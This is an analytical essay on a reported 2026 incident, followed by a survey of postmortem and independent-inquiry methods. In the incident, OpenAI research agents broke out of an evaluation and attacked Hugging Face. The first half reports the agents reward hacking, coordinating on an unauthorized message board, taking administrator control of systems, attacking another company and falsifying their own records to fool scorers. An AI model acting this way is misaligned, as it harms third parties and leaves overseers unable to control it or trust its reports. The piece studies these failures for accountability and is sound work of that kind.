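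From July 8, agents reached the internet and left one another messages by misusing a service for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board by July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

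The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders only on July 20, after an alert about its research systems. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to go outside its own systems.

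### The first explanation

OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21 in a post whose title presented the two companies as partners addressing a security incident. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and gave as the primary lesson that security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities.

This explanation placed the cause in the model layer and treated it as an ability more than a defect. A company that sells AI models risks relatively little by admitting to such a cause, because it also advertises how capable its models are. OpenAI disclosed that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off, but presented this as a normal part of measuring cybersecurity skills. It didn't mention that its staff had seen agents using a message board weeks earlier. Whoever drafted the post may not have known, because the investigation was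 only just beginning. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

AI executives soon demanded more details. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI promised on July 24 to publish a technical report once it had finished its review. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study.

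On July 28, OpenAI added that the more capable of the two models, which it had first called "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that agents from another internal model, in the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems on July 19. Both statements can be true because the July 28 assurance covered only Hugging Face.

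### What OpenAI found in the models' training

OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 26, in a 38-page technical report and a shorter blog post. The post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists four patterns of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The agents cheated on their tasks, which researchers call reward hacking when it earns a high score in an unintended way. They also rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible, communicated through unauthorized channels, and adopted goals from one another. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, but continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

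OpenAI traced some of this to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI searched past records and found that agents had probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorized messages between agents were about as common throughout, but the more serious kind, in which agents shared data, increased sharply.

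These rising rates fit the explanation that rewards taught the models to cheat. They are better evidence for it than the steady rate Anthropic found when it searched its own training records for biased reasoning. But models also become more skilled during training, so they may just have become better at finding loopholes. Retraining the model without the faulty rewards would help separate these explanations. OpenAI reported no such test and wrote only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

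It also reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one [(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)]. This strongly suggests that the hardest tasks led agents to use the board.

It doesn't establish how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well over 198. Either the estimate is too high, or models had received credit for some tasks without solving them in the intended way.

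In the technical report, OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led agents away from their goals. These factors were connected, though the phrase makes them sound like independent accidents. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and an agent that keeps working on an impossible task has more time to find a message board. In OpenAI's data, agents that did more reasoning joined the board more often.

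### What the missing safeguards would have changed

OpenAI also examined its decision to run the test without the safeguards on the models its customers use. It built an evaluation to measure how often a model breaks into surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the standing instructions and software from one of OpenAI's products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold.

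This resembles a counterfactual replay and is the most direct evidence in OpenAI's account that a different choice by the company could have prevented the attack. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. It also doesn't establish that the models themselves were safe, since a model may behave well only when reminded to.

OpenAI also wrote that if its current system for reading models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That probably overstates how well such monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had since improved its monitors at catching exactly the behavior seen in this incident, and a monitor designed in June would have lacked those improvements.

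### Decisions that OpenAI mentions but doesn't analyze

The technical report uses the phrase "root cause" when describing OpenAI's study of the models' behavior. It also records several points at which people could have stepped in, most of them in a sentence or two.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Not stated |
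| June 27 | Responders linked an alert to agents using the software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, fixed known flaws and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Leaders of the response did not know the message board existed or why it mattered | OpenAI restarted the evaluations |

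Rebuilding the service erased the messages as a side effect. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

The restart passes the but-for test most clearly, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started running after it. Stopping the earlier run on June 27 might only have delayed the trouble, since OpenAI did pause its evaluations about a week later and then resumed them without understanding what the agents had been doing. The late-May observation may have been a better opportunity, because OpenAI was then training its new research models. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the board in July came from a model it had trained while the first board was open. If staff had closed the board in May, the model would have had less practice at using one, but nobody can test whether that would have changed the outcome.

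OpenAI's two August documents also differ on whether staff fell short. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings "also contributed to this incident". By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that someone had failed to meet a standard, not only that an earlier response was possible. It did so near the end of the post, under remedies, rather than in the part headed "Understanding the incident".

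The difference may be an accident of drafting, or lawyers may have influenced it. OpenAI's outside counsel took part in the response with help from experts including CrowdStrike. Companies commonly use this arrangement in the hope of keeping findings out of court.

OpenAI postponed a full analysis of these decisions, saying it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. Such a review would need to establish whom the team told in late May, why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, who approved the restart, and whether a schedule influenced these decisions. Cruise also split its inquiry after the San Francisco crash. One firm examined the car, and another examined the conduct of Cruise's staff.

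As part of its remedies, OpenAI is writing rules about which behaviors staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. If the company needed to clarify these matters in August, they were probably unclear on June 27.

### How the outside inquiry's scope shaped its findings

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, conducted the outside inquiry. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to their misbehavior.

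The first six questions closely resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations in general. OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. It was reasonable, and the evidence suggests that the answer is yes. But it was the only question directly about whether something outside the models had contributed, and it concerned the benchmark rather than OpenAI's handling of it.

The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It covered June 26 to July 13, so the late-May observation was out of scope. The June 27 advice and the July 7 restart fell within those dates, but none of the seven questions was about staff decisions. Because the investigators were not asked to examine managers, their findings don't confirm that managers were not at fault.

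Wijk and colleagues also couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. Without the model, the investigators couldn't do the kind of replay that UK AISI used to test Mythos 5's apparent belief that its target was simulated. The investigators could read what agents wrote about their reasons, but couldn't change a belief or an instruction to see whether the research model would still attack.

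The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six because they kept finding gaps in the records. For their second draft, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and over 90% of the activity. The investigators didn't learn until this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. This was one of the report's main findings, and they would have missed it if they had stopped after the planned two days. They found clear evidence of the falsification in at least 96 transcripts, all of it in small tests.

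The investigation had another weakness. Because there was so much data, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis, but warned that they couldn't rule it out.

### Redactions and the value of good relations

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the outside report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

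Wijk and colleagues open by stating that, except where they note it, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This assurance is useful because it comes from people who had seen the full text. However, it covers only the conclusions they were allowed to reach, not what an investigator would have found by asking an eighth question.

The investigators praised OpenAI for bringing them in early and sharing so much data, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and said this affected some of their judgments about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment, although the team used about $400,000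 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

Peerally and colleagues described similar pressure on hospital investigators, who must keep working with the people they investigate. The footnote is unusual because the investigators who wrote it disclosed the pressure themselves. It shows that company relations had some influence on the text, but not that the investigators softened any particular finding.

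### What the agents were looking for

In its first statement, OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. In August, OpenAI still called attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

By their reconstruction, agents on the message board soon worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task without solving it. They inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to make a false solution appear genuine. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find clues for doing this. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

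To compare motives, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour.

| Motive that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
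| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified the motive as the scorer for about 60 agents and as solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they noted that the two motives are hard to separate. An agent may look through another agent's records for an answer, for evidence of how the scorer judged it, or both.

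OpenAI's own blog post supports much of this. It describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because they were still reasoning about the scorer. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in which motive they put first, much as Amazon and the *Financial Times* differed in which fact they called the cause of the Kiro outage.

The order still affects how serious the failure looks. Looking up answers is a familiar kind of cheating, and developers can make it harder by removing access to the answers. An agent that studies how its work is judged and falsifies records accordingly threatens the methods developers use to find out what their models are doing. According to both accounts, agents aimed this tampering at automatic graders and showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers.

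*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report also omitted the specific prompt that the agents received. Wijk and colleagues described part of that prompt, which told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. An agent that took this warning literally had a reason to hide how it got the flag, so the prompt may have encouraged agents to falsify records. Nobody has reported rerunning the test without the warning.

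### Faulty rewards or a deeper problem in the model

OpenAI's training records support the view that the agents did what had earned them rewards before. If so, the cause is an engineering fault, much like the reward for thumbs-up ratings that helped make ChatGPT flatter its users. Forlini's headline and many public comments call the agents "rogue", which suggests that they broke away from what OpenAI had trained them to do. The label would then make the agents sound responsible and draw attention away from the people who designed the rewards.

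This explanation accounts well for the habit of cheating, but less well for how far the agents took it. OpenAI has not reported rewarding a model for attacking another company. The agents must have extended what they learned to a new situation, and they did so in different ways. Some read the message board, called the attack unethical in their reasoning and refused to join.

A more pessimistic explanation begins with the same faulty rewards. Developers train models on enormous numbers of tasks, and some will always be broken or reward the wrong behavior. If a model cheats whenever it encounters one of these, repairing individual tasks won't solve the problem, because new faulty ones will keep appearing. The root cause would then be the model's disposition to get the reward by any available means, instead of reporting that the task is impossible and stopping, as a well-aligned model would.

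The transcripts provide considerable support for this view. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents across about 1,300 transcripts that considered alerting a human, and none that did. When agents held back, it was more often because of a particular method. For example, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another vetoed the message as social engineering.

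Some may take the hundredfold improvement under OpenAI's product safeguards as a sign that the problem is manageable, since ordinary instructions nearly eliminated the behavior. A pessimist would object that a model shouldn't need to be told not to break into another company. OpenAI's remedies partly address both views. It is repairing faulty training tasks, starting to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and training them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Observers will have to see how the models act in situations unlike this one to judge whether the remedies change the underlying disposition or only the behaviors OpenAI now knows to look for.

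### What public officials blame

Public officials have focused on OpenAI. In August, attorneys general from several states wrote to the company demanding transparency. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records about the research model and how the company discovered the incident, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026).

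The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on August 24 and alleged a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". OpenAI's report, published two days later, suggests that the allegation is too strong. OpenAI had sandboxes and monitoring, and its systems raised alerts on June 27 and July 5. Its staff received warnings but misjudged them, which is arguably harder to excuse than having no oversight.

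Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9. Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside inquiry and limited its data to one week. The agreed dates covered eighteen days, but the complaint is fair in practice because nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. Blumenthal also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June. He asked the company to respond by September 24 with a list of all the sites its agents had used, an explanation of why it had not disclosed them, and a statement of whether it had refused the investigators any information.

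Blumenthal wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort, which goes beyond what his source supports. The passage he cites from the outside inquiry describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked. That is still disturbing, but it is cheating on a test rather than diverting human pursuers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation of OpenAI by early September, according to a *Politico* report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A year earlier, Bonta was among the officials who approved OpenAI's restructuring under an agreement that committed the company to certain security measures, so his office had its own interest in showing that it would enforce those commitments. On November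 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

### Which explanations conflict

Several of these explanations are compatible because they account for different parts of the incident. The faulty rewards help explain why the agents cheated, and the restart explains why they had another chance to.

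| Claim | Competing claim | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were mainly looking up solutions (OpenAI) | Agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer (outside investigators) | They conflict over which motive came first, but agree that many agents had both |
| Impossible tasks drove agents to cheat (OpenAI and the outside investigators) | A well-aligned model would have stopped | Different questions: what set off the behavior, and why the model responded that way |
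| Training rewarded cheating (OpenAI) | OpenAI managed the test badly (state officials) | Different questions: why agents attacked, and why nobody prevented it |
| OpenAI had found no other activity as severe or large in scale (July 28) | The agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had disclosed (Blumenthal) | They may conflict, depending on whether posts on an abandoned site count as comparable |
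| The incident came from a rare and unexpected combination of events (OpenAI) | The attack was foreseeable (California) | They conflict |

The dispute over foreseeability matters most for OpenAI's liability. OpenAI has called the incident unprecedented, and its agents exploited some previously unreported flaws, so it can argue that no reasonable developer would have predicted a coordinated attack on another company. But California may not need to show that anyone predicted this particular attack. It can argue that by July 7 people at OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet without permission, were exchanging messages and had taken control of an internal service, and that restarting the test was likely to cause further trouble.

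How to judge the restart depends largely on whether a company "knows" something that one team has seen but the decision-makers have not. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board, although other staff had identified it on June 27. If that is correct, the restart looks less like a deliberate risk, and the failure to pass on the warning becomes a more important cause. Staff messages from late May to July 7 could show which explanation is more accurate. The outside investigators did not examine them, but California can ask the court to make OpenAI produce them.

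## Methods meant to keep an internal postmortem honest

California can ask a court for OpenAI's internal messages, but an employee writing an internal postmortem has to rely on what colleagues choose to tell her, and some of them can affect her career. Engineers and safety researchers have developed several methods to make postmortems more truthful. For most of these methods, there is a lot of advice on how to use them but little evidence that they work.

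### The bargain in a blameless postmortem

In a blameless postmortem, the company promises not to punish engineers for their part in a failure, and in return they give a full account of it. John Allspaw's 2012 post, republished on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, describes how the online marketplace Etsy did this. Engineers explain what they did and when, what they saw happen, and what they had expected and assumed. They also help design the remedies, because they know the most about their own mistakes. Allspaw therefore considers them still accountable.

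The promise not to punish engineers counters their incentive to keep quiet. Allspaw describes a cycle that begins when a company punishes someone for a failure. Other engineers trust their managers less and leave out details, the managers learn less about how people actually work, and hidden weaknesses stay in place until the next failure. Reason (1997) suggests that companies "blame and train" anyway because seeing managers act relieves anxiety, even if the system is no safer.

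Suppose the retailer's engineer had noticed the old policy page before the launch but left it for later because she thought support agents still read every refund promise. She may say only that she missed the page if she expects a reprimand, but if she feels safe explaining why she left it, the support manager learns that she was relying on a check that no longer existed.

Google has a set procedure for blameless postmortems. Everyone involved contributes to the draft, but one person is responsible for it. The draft describes gaps in the system without accusing anyone, and every repair gets an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a result that someone can check. Google advises teams to finish quickly, and its model example took less than a week. Google also rewards candor. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his software release had taken down a critical service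 for four minutes before he reversed it, and he received applause and two small bonuses from colleagues.

Google credits its blameless postmortem culture with fewer outages but gives no figures, and Allspaw gives none for Etsy. Google does report that three years after a bug erased thousands of its servers, the repairs from that incident made a similar failure much less severe. But a postmortem that blamed someone might have led to the same repairs.

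### When blamelessness protects executives

Google asks postmortem writers to assume that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". This is a sensible starting point for an engineer, but if executives refused to allow tests, the postmortem should find out what information they had instead of assuming the answer. The rule is meant to protect people with little power, but it can also protect the executives who set their working conditions.

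One of Google's own examples shows how this could happen. After an outage, a vice president says someone must have known this was a bad idea and asks why nobody listened to that person. Google recommends that an engineer respond to this breach of the rule by rephrasing the question, asking whether there were warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them. At the retailer, though, the vice president's question would be the right one, because the testers did ask for more time and the executives refused. The rephrased question could bring out the same fact, but only if someone in the room is willing to say who dismissed the warning signs.

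A blameless postmortem can still describe decisions specifically. "Executives declined two weeks of refund tests in order to launch before the autumn sale" describes a decision without calling it foolish. The method fails when writers treat naming a decision as an accusation and write "a compressed release schedule" instead. A reader can look for this by comparing how precisely the document describes the actions of people at different levels. If it gives the minute an engineer ran a command but doesn't say who set the launch date, it is probably protecting the executives more than the engineer.

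### Who decides what counts as reckless

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former pilot, has developed the idea of a "just culture", in which a company protects people who make honest mistakes but still holds people accountable for recklessness. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends this approach for AI, drawing on Dekker and on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety".

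Someone then has to decide which acts were reckless. Anyone judging after the failure knows how it ended, and leaving an old page in place looks much worse once three hundred customers have relied on it. Allspaw argues that managers can't decide this alone and must rely on the people who do the work. Engineers would know, for example, whether their colleagues routinely leave old pages in the store. But they may also have come to accept something dangerous as normal, as NASA's managers did with foam strikes.

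The same problem arises with executives, who would probably judge the launch decision by what executives usually do. An outsider would be less lenient but would know less about the business. Allspaw writes from experience at one company and doesn't compare different ways of deciding which conduct is acceptable.

Better records could make it harder to keep learning separate from punishment. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record of what AI agents did, which could be used by investigators for a blame-free analysis and by courts to decide liability. Sharing a record this way may work for software logs, but it would work badly for interviews, because an engineer who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read her account has the same reason to keep quiet as one who expects punishment from her boss.

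### The refund failure analyzed with CAST

A promise of safety makes people more willing to answer questions, but someone still has to ask the right ones. With the "five whys", the support manager might write the following:

1. Why did the chatbot promise a refund? Retrieval supplied last year's policy.
2. Why was that policy in the store? Nobody had deleted it.
3. Why not? The engineer responsible was busy with the launch.
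4. Why did nobody take over the task? The handover checklist didn't mention old policies.
5. Why not? Nobody had updated the checklist.

She would then update the checklist, which is worth doing. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), a method Leveson developed, would take her analysis further. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. To control anything, a person or program needs a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the situation, and feedback to keep that picture accurate.

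MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* demonstrates the steps on a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, in which a Comair crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew's chart didn't match the taxi route, which construction had changed. The airline had received a notice about the change but left it out of the crew's flight papers. A single tired air traffic controller was doing two jobs, and the tower's overtime budget was too small to cover the missing staff. The analysis continues up to the Federal Aviation Administration, whose inspectors had found the airport fully compliant three times in a row.

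The analyst would first state the hazard, which is that the chatbot promises customers money the retailer's policy doesn't allow. She would then draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback they get. It would run from the chatbot up through the engineers, support agents, product team and executives to the regulator, with the model provider to one side. At each level she would ask what people were responsible for, what they did, what they knew or believed, and why their actions seemed right to them. The answers here are invented but typical of what interviews might reveal.

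| Level | What people did | What they believed | Why it seemed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Left the old policy in the store | Support agents still read every refund promise | Nobody had told them otherwise |
| Support agents | Stopped reading refund promises in the spring | The product team had added another check | They no longer saw the messages |
| Product team | Removed the approval step | Agents almost never rejected a message | Managers judged the team on waiting times |
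| Executives | Refused two weeks of tests | The chatbot already worked well | The request didn't mention the missing approval step |
| Model provider | Supplied a model that sometimes drops conditions | Business customers check important answers | It couldn't see the retailer's set-up |
| Consumer regulator | Didn't require tests of sales chatbots | Complaints would reveal any problem | It had received few complaints so far |

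This reveals causes that the chain of whys misses. Suppose agents used to correct mistaken refund promises before approving them, but the software counted only rejections. The product team saw almost no rejections and concluded that the approval step was useless, even though agents were catching errors every week. Nobody broke a rule and the software worked as designed, so a chain of whys that starts from the old page doesn't reach this cause. The remedy would be to count corrections before removing a check.

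Another cause was the timing. When the product team removed the approval step in the spring, the store still held the correct policy. When the policy changed in the summer, the engineers thought an agent would catch any mistake. Each group's action was fairly safe given what it believed, and the two actions together caused the failure. A manager could find this with several chains of whys, but the technique includes no instruction to start more than one.

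CAST also requires someone to ask what the executives knew. In this version, the answer is fairly favorable to them, because the request for tests left out the most important fact. The answer would be much more damaging if the minutes showed that they had known about the missing approval step and launched anyway.

That gives executives a reason to limit the analysis. A head of product can ask for a diagram that stops at the product team, just as they can object that the launch schedule is out of scope. CAST also takes far longer than asking five questions, and its explanation of why an action seemed right can turn into a list of excuses. It produces many causes without showing how much each one mattered, and its claims about what people believed depend on interviews.

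### How CAST and STPA have been used

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025), a talk by a Google reliability engineer, compares ordinary root cause analysis with CAST on one real failure. Google Maps had imported US census data that gave wrong names to cities in six states. The ordinary analysis traced the failure to inadequate evaluation tools and poor sampling of states, and led to proposals to improve both. CAST also showed that program managers had set weak rules for importing data, because they assumed the data was uniform across states and had received only cursory feedback about earlier breaches of their rules. In addition, responsibilities during the repair were unclear, so some people fixed names by hand while others were undoing the whole import, and their work conflicted.

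Barroso concluded that CAST led to much more learning and much better recommendations. This is one person's judgment of one incident, and a second analysis usually finds more than the first. The evidence would be stronger if separate teams had used each method without seeing the other's results.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method related to CAST, looks for unsafe actions before anything has gone wrong. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) illustrate it with a 2021 outage. Software that trimmed unused computing capacity received a figure that was far too low and scheduled a drastic cut to a critical service's capacity. It waited several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received a notice about the pending cut. They report that Google has since used STPA to find hundreds of ways its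 systems could fail, and that each analysis took a few weeks of engineers' time. They don't report how many of these an ordinary review would have caught.

Researchers had begun applying STPA to AI systems by 2024, and more studies followed in 2025 and 2026, mostly based on published documents. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried it on a published sketch of a safety argument and concluded that it can find causes that less structured methods may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists ways an advanced AI can weaken the parts of a system meant to control it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies hazards in AI tools that perform safety analyses, such as a tool emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors.

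*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the study most relevant to postmortems. It uses STPA and two related methods to look for missing controls in a generic AI company, whose description was assembled from the safety policies of leading developers and other public sources. These documents described monitoring and access controls in some detail, but did not specify who was responsible for four important actions, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model's use. They did specify who could expand a model's use inside the company.

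That paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI began writing rules on who may stop a test run. The match is suggestive, but Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have such an owner without disclosing it, and that other analysts might draw the diagram differently.

Ezell and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI agents. They treat an agent's mistaken reasoning as the factor closest to the incident, then look for its causes in the system's design and surroundings, such as a web page containing malicious instructions. Google says it uses CAST in its postmortems, but its published example concerns map data. No company appears to have published a CAST analysis of an AI model's failure, so claims that the method would improve such reports remain untested.

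### Smaller safeguards

A company can change its postmortem template more easily than its method. If the template replaces the single box for the root cause with a list of contributing factors, writers no longer have to choose one. O'Reilly's *Broken Incentives and Initiatives* argues that isolating a single cause has little or no value, but offers no data to support this advice. A list can also obscure the important cause among minor ones, so the template should have fields for the evidence supporting each factor and the repair that addresses it.

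Ranking remedies by strength is meant to counter the temptation to choose the cheapest one. In Google's example of a bad postmortem, the only preventive measure is to "make humans less error-prone", and Google warns that changing people's behavior is less reliable than changing automated systems. For the retailer, a reminder to delete old policies would rank low, software that removes them automatically would rank higher, and preventing the chatbot from promising money at all would rank highest of the three. But none of these remedies addresses the decision to launch the chatbot, so a ranking that favors engineering fixes can give a high score to a plan that changes nothing for executives. Hospital records show that teams often choose weak remedies, but they don't show that a ranking would change those choices.

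A strong remedy also has to be carried out after the meeting. Pope and Sillito (2026), in *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, followed 1,362 proposed actions from 477 incident reports at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia. About 30% of the actions had no link to any tracked task or code change, so the reports don't show whether engineers carried them out. Engineers completed most of the tracked work, but it typically took more than twice as long as other changes, even though they treated it as high priority. Earlier research that Pope and Sillito cite found that organizations favor short-term actions over those that address complex underlying causes.

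Completing the repairs doesn't guarantee that the company learns the wider lesson. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes a lunch at which engineers discussed a failure that had affected millions of users. A configuration change had triggered it, and such changes had often triggered failures before. The company had fixed the specific fault each time, but the engineers doubted that it was learning the wider lesson.

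Having another team lead the review counters a team's interest in protecting its own work. Google encourages teams to question one another's postmortems, and a group of its developers, engineers and leaders meets monthly to examine the postmortem process. Reviewers from another team may notice an assumption that everyone on the original team shares. But they usually report to the same executives, and they may be lenient because they want the same treatment when their own work is reviewed. Google has not published a comparison of reviews led by the team involved and reviews led by another team.

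Dissent is easiest to lose when everyone has to sign a single text. Air accident boards publish their members' disagreements, and a company could do the same by printing a reviewer's objection next to the agreed cause. Recording objections before a launch would help even more, because nobody would later have to reconstruct the testers' request and the executives' reply from memory. People will still hesitate to object if it hurts their careers, which is why Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, want companies to reward "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers. They base this recommendation on past disasters and don't test whether such rewards work.

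Whistleblower protection is for cases where the internal process has failed. It reduces the risk to employees who tell a regulator or the public that a report left something out, and executives may be less likely to omit something if they know an employee could disclose it. But the protection often helps only after a company has retaliated, and the employee may then have to prove why she lost her job. It also depends on someone knowing the whole story. At OpenAI, the staff who saw the agents' message board in June and the leaders who restarted the tests in July each knew only part of it.

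### Blame as information

These methods mostly treat blame as an obstacle to finding out what happened, but Killoran and Park think public blame can help, because what people are angry about can show where a system failed. They think companies are wrong to dismiss this blame as scapegoating or to treat it as a communications problem, though they accept that an AI system can't be morally responsible and that blaming one can shield the people who built it.

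They divide blame into three kinds. "Ignorance" appears when people don't understand how a system reached its answer, and suggests that the company explained too little. "Diminished control" appears when people feel that a system overruled or trapped them, and suggests that it made decisions a person should have made. "Condemnation" appears when people think a system did something it should never have done, and calls for both a technical fix and a review of the standards for using the system.

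The retailer could sort its complaints this way. Customers who write that they couldn't reach anyone to confirm the refund are pointing to the missing approval step, which might never appear in the engineers' logs. Others say a shop shouldn't promise money and then refuse to pay. They are objecting to a decision the company made after the chatbot's mistake, and a postmortem about the old policy page would probably leave that decision out.

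Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece, and they haven't tested whether companies that analyze blame find causes they would otherwise miss. Public blame can also mislead. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, early attention focused on the operator in the video, while the company's lack of a safety plan became public much later. People can blame only what they can see, so complaints are better evidence of what customers experienced than of why the failure happened.

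A company can listen to public blame and still keep its postmortems blameless, because blamelessness is a promise only about how it treats its own employees. The two conflict when the company uses the same gentle language in public. An engineer may need to hear that nobody will punish her for leaving the page in the store, but a customer who has lost a refund has no reason to accept a statement that describes the failure as if nobody had made any decisions.

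## Independent investigation of AI incidents

An investigator from outside the company has no boss there to please. But people call inquiries "independent" for very different reasons, and an inquiry can be independent in one respect but not another. It helps to ask separately who starts the inquiry, sets its scope, holds the evidence, pays for the work, edits the report and publishes the report.

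Suppose the retailer hires consultants to find out why its chatbot promised refunds. The consultants have never met the executives and would not lie for them, but the retailer decided to hold the inquiry, wrote the questions, chooses which logs to hand over and pays the consultants. It can also ask for changes to the draft or withhold the report. If the retailer asks only how the retrieval software behaved, the report can be accurate and still leave out the tests that executives refused.

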